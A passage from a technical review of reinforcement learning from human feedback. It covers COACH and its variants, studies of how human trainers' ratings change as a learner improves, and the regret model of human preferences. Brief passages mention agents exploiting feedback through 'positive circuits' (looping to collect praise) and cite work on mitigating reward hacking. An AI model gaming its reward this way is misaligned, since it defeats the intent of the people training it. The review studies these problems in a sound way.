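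Each participant watched three runs and rated every step on a slider like the one Ho and colleagues used, with a range of −50 to +50 and zero for "do nothing". The dog followed a script regardless of the ratings. On the first two runs, one group saw a bad dog, another an alright dog and another a good dog. On the third run, the dog took the alright route in every group.

The table shows how each group rated the first step of the third run. It also gives the sign the ratings would have if people were reporting advantage (how much better the step was than the dog's usual behaviour) or optimal advantage (how far it fell short of the best step).

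| First two runs | Mean rating | Median rating | Sign if people report advantage | Sign if people report optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (improving dog) | +9.8 | +24 | Positive | Negative |
| Alright (steady dog) | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero | Negative |
| Good (degrading dog) | −10.8 | −18 | Negative | Negative |

Ratings of the improving dog differed significantly from those of each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both, after correcting for multiple comparisons). Ratings of the steady and degrading dogs did not differ significantly. People therefore don't give each step a fixed rating, contrary to what TAMER, SABL and Policy Shaping assume.

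The evidence that people praised the improving dog is weaker. Its mean rating was significantly above zero only on a one-sided test (Z = 1.71), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The median was much higher than the mean, so many people clearly rewarded the step while some others punished it. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part, but a rough estimate from their averages and test statistics is 15 to 20 per group.

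### How well advantage fits the ratings

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage function is a good model of human feedback. People's ratings of the improving dog support this conclusion, but their ratings of the steady dog do not. The steady dog took its usual first step, so it did no better or worse than usual and its advantage was zero. Yet people rated it the most harshly. If their ratings had matched advantage exactly, the degrading dog would have received the lowest ratings.

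For the steady and degrading dogs, the ratings look more like optimal advantage. All the raters had seen the best route in the examples and could tell that it did not include a step to the left.

Even the praise for the improving dog does not exactly match advantage, which is calculated as if the learner returns to its usual policy after the step. A bad dog that stepped left and then resumed its old habits might well have crossed the green tiles anyway, in which case the step gained nothing. People who praised the step probably recognised it as the start of the detour and gave the dog credit for a new plan.

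All three results may arise because people compare a learner with what they expect of it by now, given the feedback it has had. Participants with a steady dog had already rated the same step twice and may have become impatient when nothing changed. Those with a degrading dog may have been more forgiving of a first lapse. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and ratings of one step in one task are not enough to confirm or reject it.

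Exact advantage also doesn't explain the trainers' positive bias. Human feedback seems to combine some general encouragement with comparisons to the learner's past behaviour and to the right behaviour.

### Ratings of game players after better and worse ones

In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported a similar effect from a larger set of experiments but explained it differently. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk for six experiments, in which participants watched programs play the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout and rated each performance from 1 to 5. Everyone rated a moderately skilled program, some after watching a beginner program, others after watching an expert one, and the control group before seeing any other. Excluding people who failed an attention check left 31 to 41 people in each of the groups they compared.

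In all three games, people who had just seen a beginner rated the moderate program higher than the control group did, and those who had just seen an expert rated it lower. In Pong, the effect was no longer significant when the rated program was nearly as good as the expert.

Advantage predicts this order, which did not appear with the degrading dog. But the control group had no earlier performance to compare with, so the study has no equivalent of the steady dog, whose harsh ratings fit advantage worst.

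Ramesh and colleagues attribute the shift to a contrast effect, a known bias in which people judge something partly by how it differs from what they have just seen. They cite evidence that the previous athlete influences how gymnastics judges score the next one. If they are right, viewers shift their ratings by mistake rather than to guide the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues' participants could have made the same mistake. Researchers could test this by showing people a dog that behaves badly and then having them rate a different dog. A contrast effect should still raise the second dog's ratings, even though that dog had not improved.

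For a learner with only one trainer, the cause matters less than how the algorithm uses her feedback, because in either case the trainer compares the learner mainly with its own recent behaviour. Falling rewards can greatly harm an algorithm that maximises reward, though they don't always. Ramesh and colleagues simulated trainers whose rewards shrank as a program's best score rose, and trained the program to maximise those rewards. In Breakout, its average score fell from 24.2 to 0.4 or less when the rewards shrank exponentially, but rose to 40.9 when they shrank linearly, in a single adjustment halfway through training.

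### From the policy gradient to COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues had another reason for choosing advantage. Behaviour analysis, the field that studies how consequences change behaviour, recommends three practices to trainers, and all of them depend on the learner's current policy:

- Under diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. She then has less work to do and needs no separate moment at which training ends.
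- Under differential feedback, she reacts more strongly to large improvements and large mistakes, which tells the learner what matters most.
- Under policy shaping (not the algorithm of the same name), she praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and criticises it later. The learner always has a direction to follow, even if it is still far from the best policy.

Advantage has all three properties. It measures the size of an improvement, shrinks to zero as the learner adopts an action, and can change sign as the learner gets better, as it did in the three-action example.

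COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an algorithm for learning from this kind of feedback. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the "actor" chooses actions and the "critic" estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimates with the trainer's feedback.

The actor's policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. Let ρ be the expected return from the start of the task. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which a small change to θ raises ρ fastest:

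∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted by γ, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. The formula covers every action in every state, but the agent can only learn from the actions it takes. To get round this, multiply and divide each term by π(a|s):

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) [∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)] Q^π(s,a)

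This is now an average over the agent's own behaviour, so every action it takes provides one sample. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the agent trying some actions more often than others.

The average stays the same if one subtracts any number v(s) from all the Q-values in a state, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

Σₐ ∇π(a|s) v(s) = v(s) ∇[Σₐ π(a|s)] = v(s) ∇1 = 0

If v(s) is the value of the state, V^π(s), what remains of each Q-value is the advantage. COACH puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

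θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates raise the expected return on average. With a suitable learning rate α, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it, though a very different policy might be better. The proof also requires the agent to sample its actions from π.

Suppose a robot has three equally likely actions, and COACH sets their probabilities using a stored preference for each. With a learning rate α of 0.05, feedback of +1 for turning left raises the preference for "left" by 0.033 and lowers each of the others by 0.017. The probability of turning left rises from 33.3% to 34.5%. Feedback of zero changes nothing, so the robot keeps what it has learned when the trainer stops giving feedback.

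### Encouragement and the choice of v(s)

Since v(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in a state, COACH can also tolerate constant encouragement. With two actions, A and B, the average change in the preference for B is

α π(A|s) π(B|s) (f_B − f_A)

When an agent chooses between two actions, COACH's average update depends on the difference between their feedback values, not on their absolute levels. Suppose the agent chooses A 90% of the time, and B is better by 1. The advantages are −0.1 for A and +0.9 for B. If the trainer adds 0.5 to both, the agent gets +0.4 for A and +1.4 for B, but on average it still shifts towards B as quickly as before. A lasting positive bias therefore doesn't necessarily stop COACH from learning.

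In a short training session, the average may be a poor guide. The agent in this example strengthens its bad habit every time it chooses A, and only the larger correction after B offsets this. If it happens not to try B for a while, A becomes more likely and B even rarer. A trainer who encourages everything may run out of patience before the agent has tried B often enough to correct the habit.

### Reaction times and longer stretches of behaviour

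MacGlashan and colleagues adapted the rule for robots that act many times a second. At each step, Real-time COACH does the following:

1. It chooses an action and adds up any feedback that has just arrived, so several quick key presses make a stronger signal.
2. It looks back a fixed number of steps, d, to find the action that the trainer was probably reacting to.
3. It multiplies its eligibility trace, a fading record of earlier actions, by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds ∇π/π for the action it found.
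4. It changes θ by α times the feedback times the trace.

At λ = 0, only one action gets credit. Higher values spread the credit over earlier actions, which helps when feedback is rare or concerns a whole sequence of actions. The algorithm can keep several traces with different values of λ and let the trainer choose among them.

A trace also gives an action credit for feedback on later actions. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, showed why this is harmless if the feedback is exactly the advantage. The advantages of later actions average to zero, so only feedback on the action itself affects the average update. Constant encouragement does not average to zero. In a task that ends at the goal, a long trace would give more credit to actions that delayed reaching it, because more encouragement would follow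 them. This could bring back the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found.

Because a designer can't know in advance which kind of feedback people will give, Shah and colleagues also considered trainers who report the immediate reward for an action and trainers who send 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. They argue that the original COACH may settle on the wrong policy in both cases because it does not discount feedback by γ. In one of their examples, the learner chooses between 10 points now and 4 points now followed by 10 more a step later. The delayed reward is worth waiting for only if γ is above 0.6, but an algorithm that ignores γ would always wait.

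Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t of an episode by γᵗ. They prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, though possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the policy stops improving without being the best. The γᵗ factor could be a problem for a fast robot. At γ = 0.99, it shrinks feedback to less than 1% of its original size after 500 steps, or about 17 seconds for a robot that acts 30 times a second.

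### Simulated trainers in a small grid

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on an enlarged version of the dog's task, a grid of eight by five tiles. The agent earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for stepping on any of six tiles on the direct route. A program gave the feedback, and each combination of algorithm and feedback ran 99 times. The program ended an episode if the agent had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

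| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's points only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did badly with λ = 0, reasonably with λ = 0.9 |
| Mainly +1 for each correct action | Fell into positive circuits | Did best | Did almost as well as TAMER |
| Advantage over the learner's current policy | Mostly did badly, and 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | Did badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

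COACH did best with advantage feedback, which is unsurprising because each kind of feedback suited one of the algorithms. The simulated trainer also calculated the advantage from the learner's actual policy, which a human trainer can't see. The more useful result is that COACH also worked with the other kinds of feedback, although it needed an eligibility trace to learn from the task's reward.

The comparison with TAMER is also weak because it uses a simplified version that updates its predictions differently. Knox and Stone's version moves its prediction towards the latest feedback. According to the update rule that MacGlashan and colleagues printed, their simplified version adds a fraction of each piece of feedback to the old prediction. Repeated praise therefore raises the prediction without limit, so this version does not learn to predict feedback. Its failures are weak evidence about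 how the original would perform.

Shah and colleagues also found that TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in a test on a ten-by-ten grid, although they ran each algorithm only ten times. Q-learning did well with all three of their kinds of feedback. One of these gave 1 for each correct action, which resembles the feedback that had trapped Q-learning in circuits in the earlier test. Their explanation is that every wrong action loses the agent a point. This is true if the feedback never ends. But if the task stops at the goal, the agent can step back and forth and earn a point every second step, which can be another positive circuit.

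### A robot that unlearned a rewarded behaviour

One of the researchers then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. Its camera picked up a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder, but the trainer could not see how the software represented the images. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4.

The robot learned to follow the ball, to approach the ball when it was far away and retreat when it was near, and to hide from the ball by backing or turning away. TAMER learned these behaviours too. The researcher then taught two more behaviours in stages:

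- To make the robot go back and forth between the objects, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately taught it to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot combined the two lessons.
- To make the robot go to the cylinder, the trainer used a method from animal training called luring. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. Feedback of +4 then reinforced the whole journey, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

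COACH learned each of the five behaviours in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking them. TAMER failed at the two that required training in stages. While learning about the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball. It failed to learn from luring because it had no way to credit a long stretch of behaviour. In COACH, the +4 button used a trace with λ = 0.9999, so an action's share of the credit halved about every four minutes. With the ordinary trace, where λ = 0.95, it halved in less than half a second. The luring result is therefore better evidence for using a long trace than for treating feedback as advantage.

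MacGlashan and colleagues also set up a situation in which TAMER unlearned what its trainer was rewarding. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay still by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward.

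The single press was weaker than the feedback TAMER had learned to predict, so the predicted feedback for staying fell below the predicted feedback for moving forward. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

This is a real flaw in TAMER when trainers give less praise over time, although the example was deliberate and used an unusually sharp drop, from many presses to one. The rest of the robot study demonstrates that COACH can learn from diminishing and differential feedback. It doesn't show whether ordinary people would give such feedback well enough, because the only trainer had helped to design the algorithm and gave these kinds of feedback deliberately.

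### Deep COACH in Minecraft

Both algorithms on the robot relied on image features that the researchers designed by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) wanted an agent to learn directly from the pixels of the video game Minecraft. They first trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the game, without any feedback. Deep COACH then used the compressed images as input to a small policy network, which was the only part that learned from the trainer's feedback.

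To learn more from each piece of feedback, Deep COACH stores it with up to ten of the steps that led to it, then trains repeatedly on random samples of these records. It also strongly favours keeping the probabilities of different actions close together. A few pieces of feedback can then change which action is most likely, so the trainer can see that her feedback works.

In one task, the agent had to find a gold block in a square room. In the other, it had to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room. Two of the researchers did all the training, running the first task five times and the second three times for each algorithm. With Deep COACH, they needed fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes to teach either task.

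After a few episodes, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reached the gold block consistently. The original COACH, which used a simpler policy on the same compressed images, sometimes never reached it. Its policy could also favour one action so strongly that no amount of feedback would change it. In the other task, Deep COACH learned to patrol, while Deep TAMER went round more slowly and often stopped. Deep COACH occasionally forgot what it had learned but usually recovered after a few more updates, whereas in some runs Deep TAMER never recovered.

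Arumugam and colleagues describe the feedback for Deep COACH as policy-dependent because it decreased as the agent improved. But feedback for Deep TAMER decreased too, and the trainers knew how the algorithms worked. Most of the trainers' early signals to Deep COACH in the gold-block task were negative, unlike those of most volunteers in earlier studies. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with untrained users for later work and did not claim that most people would succeed.

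Deep COACH also departs from the theory behind COACH by always taking the most likely action. It does this because random choices would make the agent's behaviour hard to judge. But the average that protects COACH from constant encouragement depends on the agent trying different actions, so in Deep COACH an encouraging trainer could strengthen a bad habit with nothing to offset it.

Stored feedback can also become outdated. Suppose the trainer praises a mediocre action because it is an improvement for a beginner. Deep COACH may learn from that praise again ten minutes later, when the same action would be worse than what the agent usually does. The algorithm corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take the action, but not for changes in how the trainer would judge it. Arumugam and colleagues set no limit on how many old records it could keep. Outdated feedback may do little harm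 in a 15-minute session with fewer than 100 signals, but it would matter more in a longer one.

### Changing standards in later systems

Researchers now often take the advantage interpretation for granted. For example, the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that MacGlashan and colleagues showed that feedback depends on the learner's policy, and it presents the use of advantage as the consequence. The dependence is well supported, but the ratings of the steady dog make the step to advantage less secure.

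Some newer systems treat changes in feedback as a problem. *GUIDE* (2024) describes an algorithm that turns continuous human feedback into rewards and trains a second network to predict that feedback, so that it can eventually replace the person. The paper acknowledges that people's criteria often change during training, but the second network, like TAMER's model, cannot represent that change.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) tried to solve this problem with existing data from 50 people, who had each guided agents in three games for five or ten minutes per game. They found that the same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour. They suggested that people reward exploration early but later expect the agent to pursue its goal. The inconsistency was less obvious in Bowling than in the other two games, which needed more exploration.

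Their evidence does not rule out inconsistency. In a small study with eight raters, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found that people frequently gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar scores. To separate inconsistency from a reaction to the learner, we need to know how much ratings vary when the learner stays the same. The design of *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023) would allow us to measure this, since 90 online workers rated the same 100 clips of a robot in two identical sessions. It would be useful to extend the dog experiment with a similar comparison in which the learner improved or got worse between sessions.

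Ji and Chen avoid the problem of changing standards by comparing only judgments that a person made within the same five-second window. Each window contains ten judgments, which form 45 pairs. The behaviour with the higher rating in each pair counts as preferred, but ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. A reward model then learns from these preferences and guides the agent after the person has left.

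This method worked better than predicting the ratings directly when the feedback was good. A version that combined many people's reward models was more robust, and it outperformed rewards written by experts in the more complex games. As with COACH, how much a trainer praises overall doesn't matter. But the method fits a single reward model to the whole session, so a preference from the first minute, when the agent could barely play, counts as much as one from the last minute.

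## Regret as a model of human preferences

Participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' study gave low ratings to a dog that kept taking its usual detour, and they seemed to be comparing its route with the best one rather than with its habits. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people make the same kind of comparison when they choose the better of two pieces of behaviour. Two of these researchers, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, had created TAMER.

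### Two ways to score a segment

To learn a reward function from pairwise preferences, an algorithm needs a formula for how a person's rewards lead to her choice between two segments (short stretches of behaviour).

The usual formula starts from partial return, the sum of the rewards within a segment. It assumes that people tend to choose the segment with the higher partial return, and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. The logistic function turns the difference x into a probability:

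logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A difference of 0 in partial return gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Knox and colleagues keep the logistic function but replace partial return with regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones.

| | Partial return | Regret |
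|---|---|---|
| Number for each segment | Sum of r over its steps | Sum of V*(s) − Q*(s,a) over its steps |
| Probability of choosing segment 1 over segment 2 | logistic(return₁ − return₂) | logistic(regret₂ − regret₁) |

The regret formula subtracts in the opposite order because less regret is better. If chance plays no part in the task, the values of the intermediate states cancel out, and the regret of a segment is

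regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Regret includes partial return, but it also depends on how good the agent's position is at the start and at the end.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that costs 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each have a partial return of −2, but one contains only good moves and the other only bad ones. Suppose both start five steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −5. The good segment ends three steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The bad segment ends seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A person is equally likely to choose either segment under the partial return model, but chooses the good one 98% of the time under the regret model.

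The same problem arises in chess or football if the only reward comes at the end of the game. A segment that stops before the end has the same partial return whether it shows a brilliant move or a blunder. Partial return can even favour the worse segment. For example, a segment of a car speeding towards a wall can have a higher partial return than one of a car avoiding a crash but getting scraped, because only the scrape has been penalised so far.

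The two models predict the same preferences when the task is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has simulated raters compare whole trajectories instead of short segments. This makes it harder for the algorithm to identify which step decided the comparison.

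### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the trip. Other moves cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin gave 1 dollar back, and a roadblock cost 1 more.

The instructions gave participants all these amounts and told them to aim for the most profit. Participants drove the van on small practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then made two trips on the real map. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long. They could choose either segment, call them the same, or answer "can't tell", which the researchers discarded. Bad driving was easy to recognise on this map, but the best route was often hard to find, so the regret model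 was tested on raters who did not always know the best move.

Of the 143 participants, 58 did poorly on a comprehension test, and another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Knox and colleagues removed both groups, leaving 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The results therefore describe attentive raters who had learned the reward function, and are weaker evidence of how careless or confused raters choose.

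To compare the models, Knox and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the recorded choices. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 54% and 56%. Regret is the better model, but it still predicts individual choices poorly, partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

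They also fitted a more flexible model with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula. The table shows these weights, scaled so that the weight on partial return is 1.

| | Value at the start | Partial return | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The raters cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the money it made on the way, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model requires. So they gave some unearned credit to a van that started next to the destination and drove straight in.

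Knox and colleagues then learned a reward function with each model and calculated the best policy for it. They scored the policies on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal driving. With all the preferences, both models produced nearly optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often.

This comparison favors partial return more than it appears to. The researchers first collected 1,437 preferences. From these, the regret model produced a policy that scored 0.999, while the partial return model produced one that scored −12.7, far worse than random. The researchers collected the remaining preferences solely to help the partial return model, and added pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other. When they removed those pairs, the partial return policy's score returned to −12.7.

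### What unlimited choices can reveal

The failure occurs because, under the partial return model, people's choices contain no information about whether an extra move is good or bad. Suppose the true reward is −1 per move. Changing it to +1 adds 6 points to every three-move segment, so the difference between any two segments stays the same and the model predicts the same choices. But the best policy changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. Knox and Stone found the same problem when people gave too much praise, but here it can occur without excessive praise.

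The regret model does not have this gap. If each move earned a point, driving to the goal would be a mistake, so a person who chose by regret would make different choices.

Knox and colleagues state the general result in terms of identifiability. Suppose a preference model generates infinitely many choices between all possible pairs of segments of some fixed length. The model is identifiable if every reward function and discount factor that best fits those choices has the same set of optimal policies as the true ones. They prove that the regret model has this property in any task, as follows:

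1. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The segments with zero regret therefore come top of the person's ranking.
2. A reward function that reproduces all her choices must reproduce her ranking, including the segments at the top.
3. Those segments contain exactly the actions for which Q*(s,a) = V*(s). A policy is optimal if it uses only such actions, so the two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

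The proof holds as long as the person chooses the segment with less regret more than half the time. It guarantees the right policies, though not the exact rewards.

Knox and colleagues give several counterexamples for partial return. In one, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning w points and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if w is 11 (average gain 0.5) but not if w is 9 (average loss 0.5). A person who always chooses the higher partial return ranks winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so no number of her choices can reveal whether the agent should gamble. A person who chooses by regret prefers the gamble when w is 11, even if she sees it lose, and the safe action when w is 9, even if she sees the gamble win.

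This counterexample requires a person who never makes a mistake. If she errs as the logistic formula predicts, she will choose safety over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons at w = 11 and once in 8,000 at w = 9. With unlimited data, the algorithm could distinguish the two values of w from the exact rate of her rarest mistakes, but real people are unlikely to follow the formula that closely.

The problem with constant shifts is more serious in practice because it remains when people make mistakes. It affects any task that can end after different numbers of steps, including most tasks with a goal. Designers can avoid it by giving every episode the same length, or by fixing the reward after the end at zero and including segments that end early. Both solutions assume something about what the person wants. But she may think, for example, that a van that has finished its delivery is free to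 earn money elsewhere.

The theorem shows what people's choices would reveal if they followed the regret model exactly, but the fitted weights show that they do not. Knox and colleagues also ran simulations on 100 random maps, where each model learned from its own generated choices. With 30 choices, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 choices, the figures were 96 and 91. But when each model learned from choices generated by the other, the regret model did worse than the partial-return model. An algorithm that assumes regret may therefore lose more performance if its raters judge in some other way.

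### Knowing the best move

The regret model assumes that the rater can tell good decisions from bad ones. On a small map with the destination in view, most people can roughly do this, even if they can't find the best route. The assumption is stronger when the rater knows less than the agent. If a robot takes a shortcut that the rater doesn't know about, she may think it is lost and choose the other segment. The algorithm will then infer that she wants the robot to avoid the shortcut.

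*SP3O* (2026) makes this objection and proposes a compromise between the two models. The rater only has to understand what tends to happen under the policy she is evaluating, which she can pick up from watching the segments. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, go further and allow her to be wrong about the future. In their model, a person compares the "bootstrapped return" of each segment, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes as

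bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

Here V(end) is the reward the person expects to come afterward, whether or not she is right. Marklund and Van Roy show that an algorithm can still infer her goals from such choices.

When two segments in the delivery study start in the same place, V*(start) cancels out of the regret formula. Regret and bootstrapped return then predict the same choices if the rater expects optimal driving after each segment ends. Most of the evidence for regret is therefore evidence that people look ahead. Only the weight on the starting position shows whether they also judge how well the driver used its opportunities, and the estimated weight was about halfway between the values the two models predict. Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions with a model that left out the starting position. That model never did better than regret, which is some further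 support for including the starting position.

Regret is also hard to compute. V* and Q* depend on the person's reward function, which the algorithm is still learning. Each time the algorithm updates its estimate of that function, the best policy may change, and computing regret exactly would mean solving the whole task again.

Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a stock of policies in advance, 70 of them for the delivery map. For each policy, they calculated how much of each reward component (such as brick road, coins and sheep) it would encounter from each square. Multiplying these amounts by the current guess at the rewards gives the policy's value, and the highest value in the stock is the estimate of V*. The estimate will be too low if the stock contains no good policy for the current guess. To make the test realistic, they removed every policy that was optimal for the true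 rewards.

The method worked with six reward components and 100 squares, but it was slower than learning from partial return. The quality of the fit also fluctuated during training, so the researchers kept the best reward function from any point in the run. They describe how to choose policies for the stock as an open question. A good stock would be much harder to prepare for a robot with cameras, because nobody can list the reward components beforehand.

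### Teaching people to follow a model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose instead of improving the preference model. They wanted to affect how people turn their goals into choices without changing the goals. In each experiment, they helped one group follow partial return and another follow regret, while a control group received neither kind of help.

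They tried four versions:

- Participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen while they chose, though nobody told them to use it.
- Participants learned to calculate one of the two numbers, practised choosing by it with corrections, and then compared segments from the delivery game.
- Participants had the same training but then compared segments from a new game about a spaceship, with different rewards.
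- Participants had no special training, but the question changed from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly if it always picked the segment with the better number.

| | Partial return, control group | Partial return, after help | Regret, control group | Regret, after help |
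|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| New question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

The four control groups provide a new test of the original finding, and in each one regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The first group adds little, because its data are probably the same as the 2022 study's, or nearly the same. (Both datasets came from 50 people and included 375 choices from the second round of collection.) Everyone in that experiment had also seen the "opportunity cost", or regret, of their own routes during practice. The other three groups are better evidence because they saw only a running score, which is partial return, during practice, and regret still predicted their choices better by 13 to 15 percentage points.

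These three groups had only nine or ten people each. The statistical tests treated every choice as a separate observation, so one unusual person could count up to 50 times. In the same-game training experiment, comprehension and attention checks removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining participants may not have been comparable.

The number on the screen had a large effect, but in practice a designer cannot show it without already knowing the reward function. People also don't always follow such a number. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot with each clip's total reward displayed above it. For one kind of pair, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This counts against partial return but doesn't particularly support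 regret, since people who dislike clumsy movement may want something that the programmed reward leaves out.

People in the delivery game followed whichever model they were trained on, partly because the researchers had told them which number to use and then asked which path had more of it. But people who had learned regret said they agreed with the rule more often. Their average rating was 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for people who had learned partial return.

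In the spaceship game, training in partial return still worked but training in regret had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate after learning two games. The regret group found it harder to focus, but their average rating for difficulty was only 2.4 out of 7. The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that the control group may have already followed regret so closely that training could add little. This could also explain why asking about "better decision-making" made no difference.

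Closer agreement with a model did not always lead to better policies. After training in partial return, people followed that model much more closely in the delivery game, but the reward functions learned from their choices were worse than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem. A person who follows partial return closely stops giving the algorithm the information that partial return leaves out.

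They also tested how the wording of the question affected choices in a game with chance. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random, so a good decision could end badly. With ten people per group, neither new question significantly moved choices towards the model it was meant to encourage. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was supposed to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved choices towards the regret model. How people weigh decisions against luck is therefore still unclear.

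### The best policy or the learner's own

COACH takes feedback as a measure of A^π, which compares an action with the learner's own behaviour, whereas the regret model uses A*, which compares it with the best possible behaviour. If the regret model is right, people's choice between two segments should not depend on how good the learner is. The delivery study couldn't test this because the participants judged isolated clips and had no learner to follow.

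Pairwise choices would also hide much of the effect that MacGlashan and colleagues found in ratings. In a task without chance or discounting, the advantages in a segment add up in the same way for any policy π:

sum of A^π = partial return + V^π(end) − V^π(start)

If both segments start in the same state, the last term cancels. In the earlier example with three actions, a trainer who reports A^π changes her verdict on the middle action as the learner improves. But when she chooses between the middle action and the first, she prefers the middle one by the same margin for both learners, so her choices don't show that her standards have risen.

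Her choice can still depend on V^π(end), which is how well she expects the agent to do afterwards. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is best for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. They propose that people judge each action by its advantage under the policy they believe the agent will follow.

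Suppose that, after taking the risky road, the agent either gains 1 point or loses 1, while the safe road is worth 0. The regret model assumes that the agent will act correctly and gain the point, so it predicts that a person will choose the risky road 73% of the time. But if she expects the agent to lose a point four times out of five, the risky road is worth −0.6 to her, and she chooses the safe one about 65% of the time. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for the regret model but acknowledges that a preference may reverse if the person expects things to go badly.

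In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues changed what people believed about an agent's abilities and found that those people's preferences changed significantly. This result is evidence against the strict regret model, in which the agent's abilities make no difference. The study does not show that people use the learner's current policy, as COACH assumes they do. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people may instead be thinking of similar agents they have known, or of the best such an agent could ever do.

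They argue that raters whose choices will train an agent should ideally consider what it will be able to do after learning from those choices. Their simulations show that it is often a mistake for raters to assume a perfect agent, as regret requires. The assumption is right if the agent can learn any policy and receives unlimited error-free choices. With less data or a weaker agent, a rater who prefers the cliff road because a perfect driver would take it may teach a clumsy driver to take that road and go over the edge.

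## Using a learned advantage as if it were a reward

Most RLHF systems assume that people choose by partial return. If people actually choose by regret, these systems fit the wrong formula to their data. In 2023, Knox and colleagues worked out what the algorithm learns in that case and why agents trained this way still tend to perform well.

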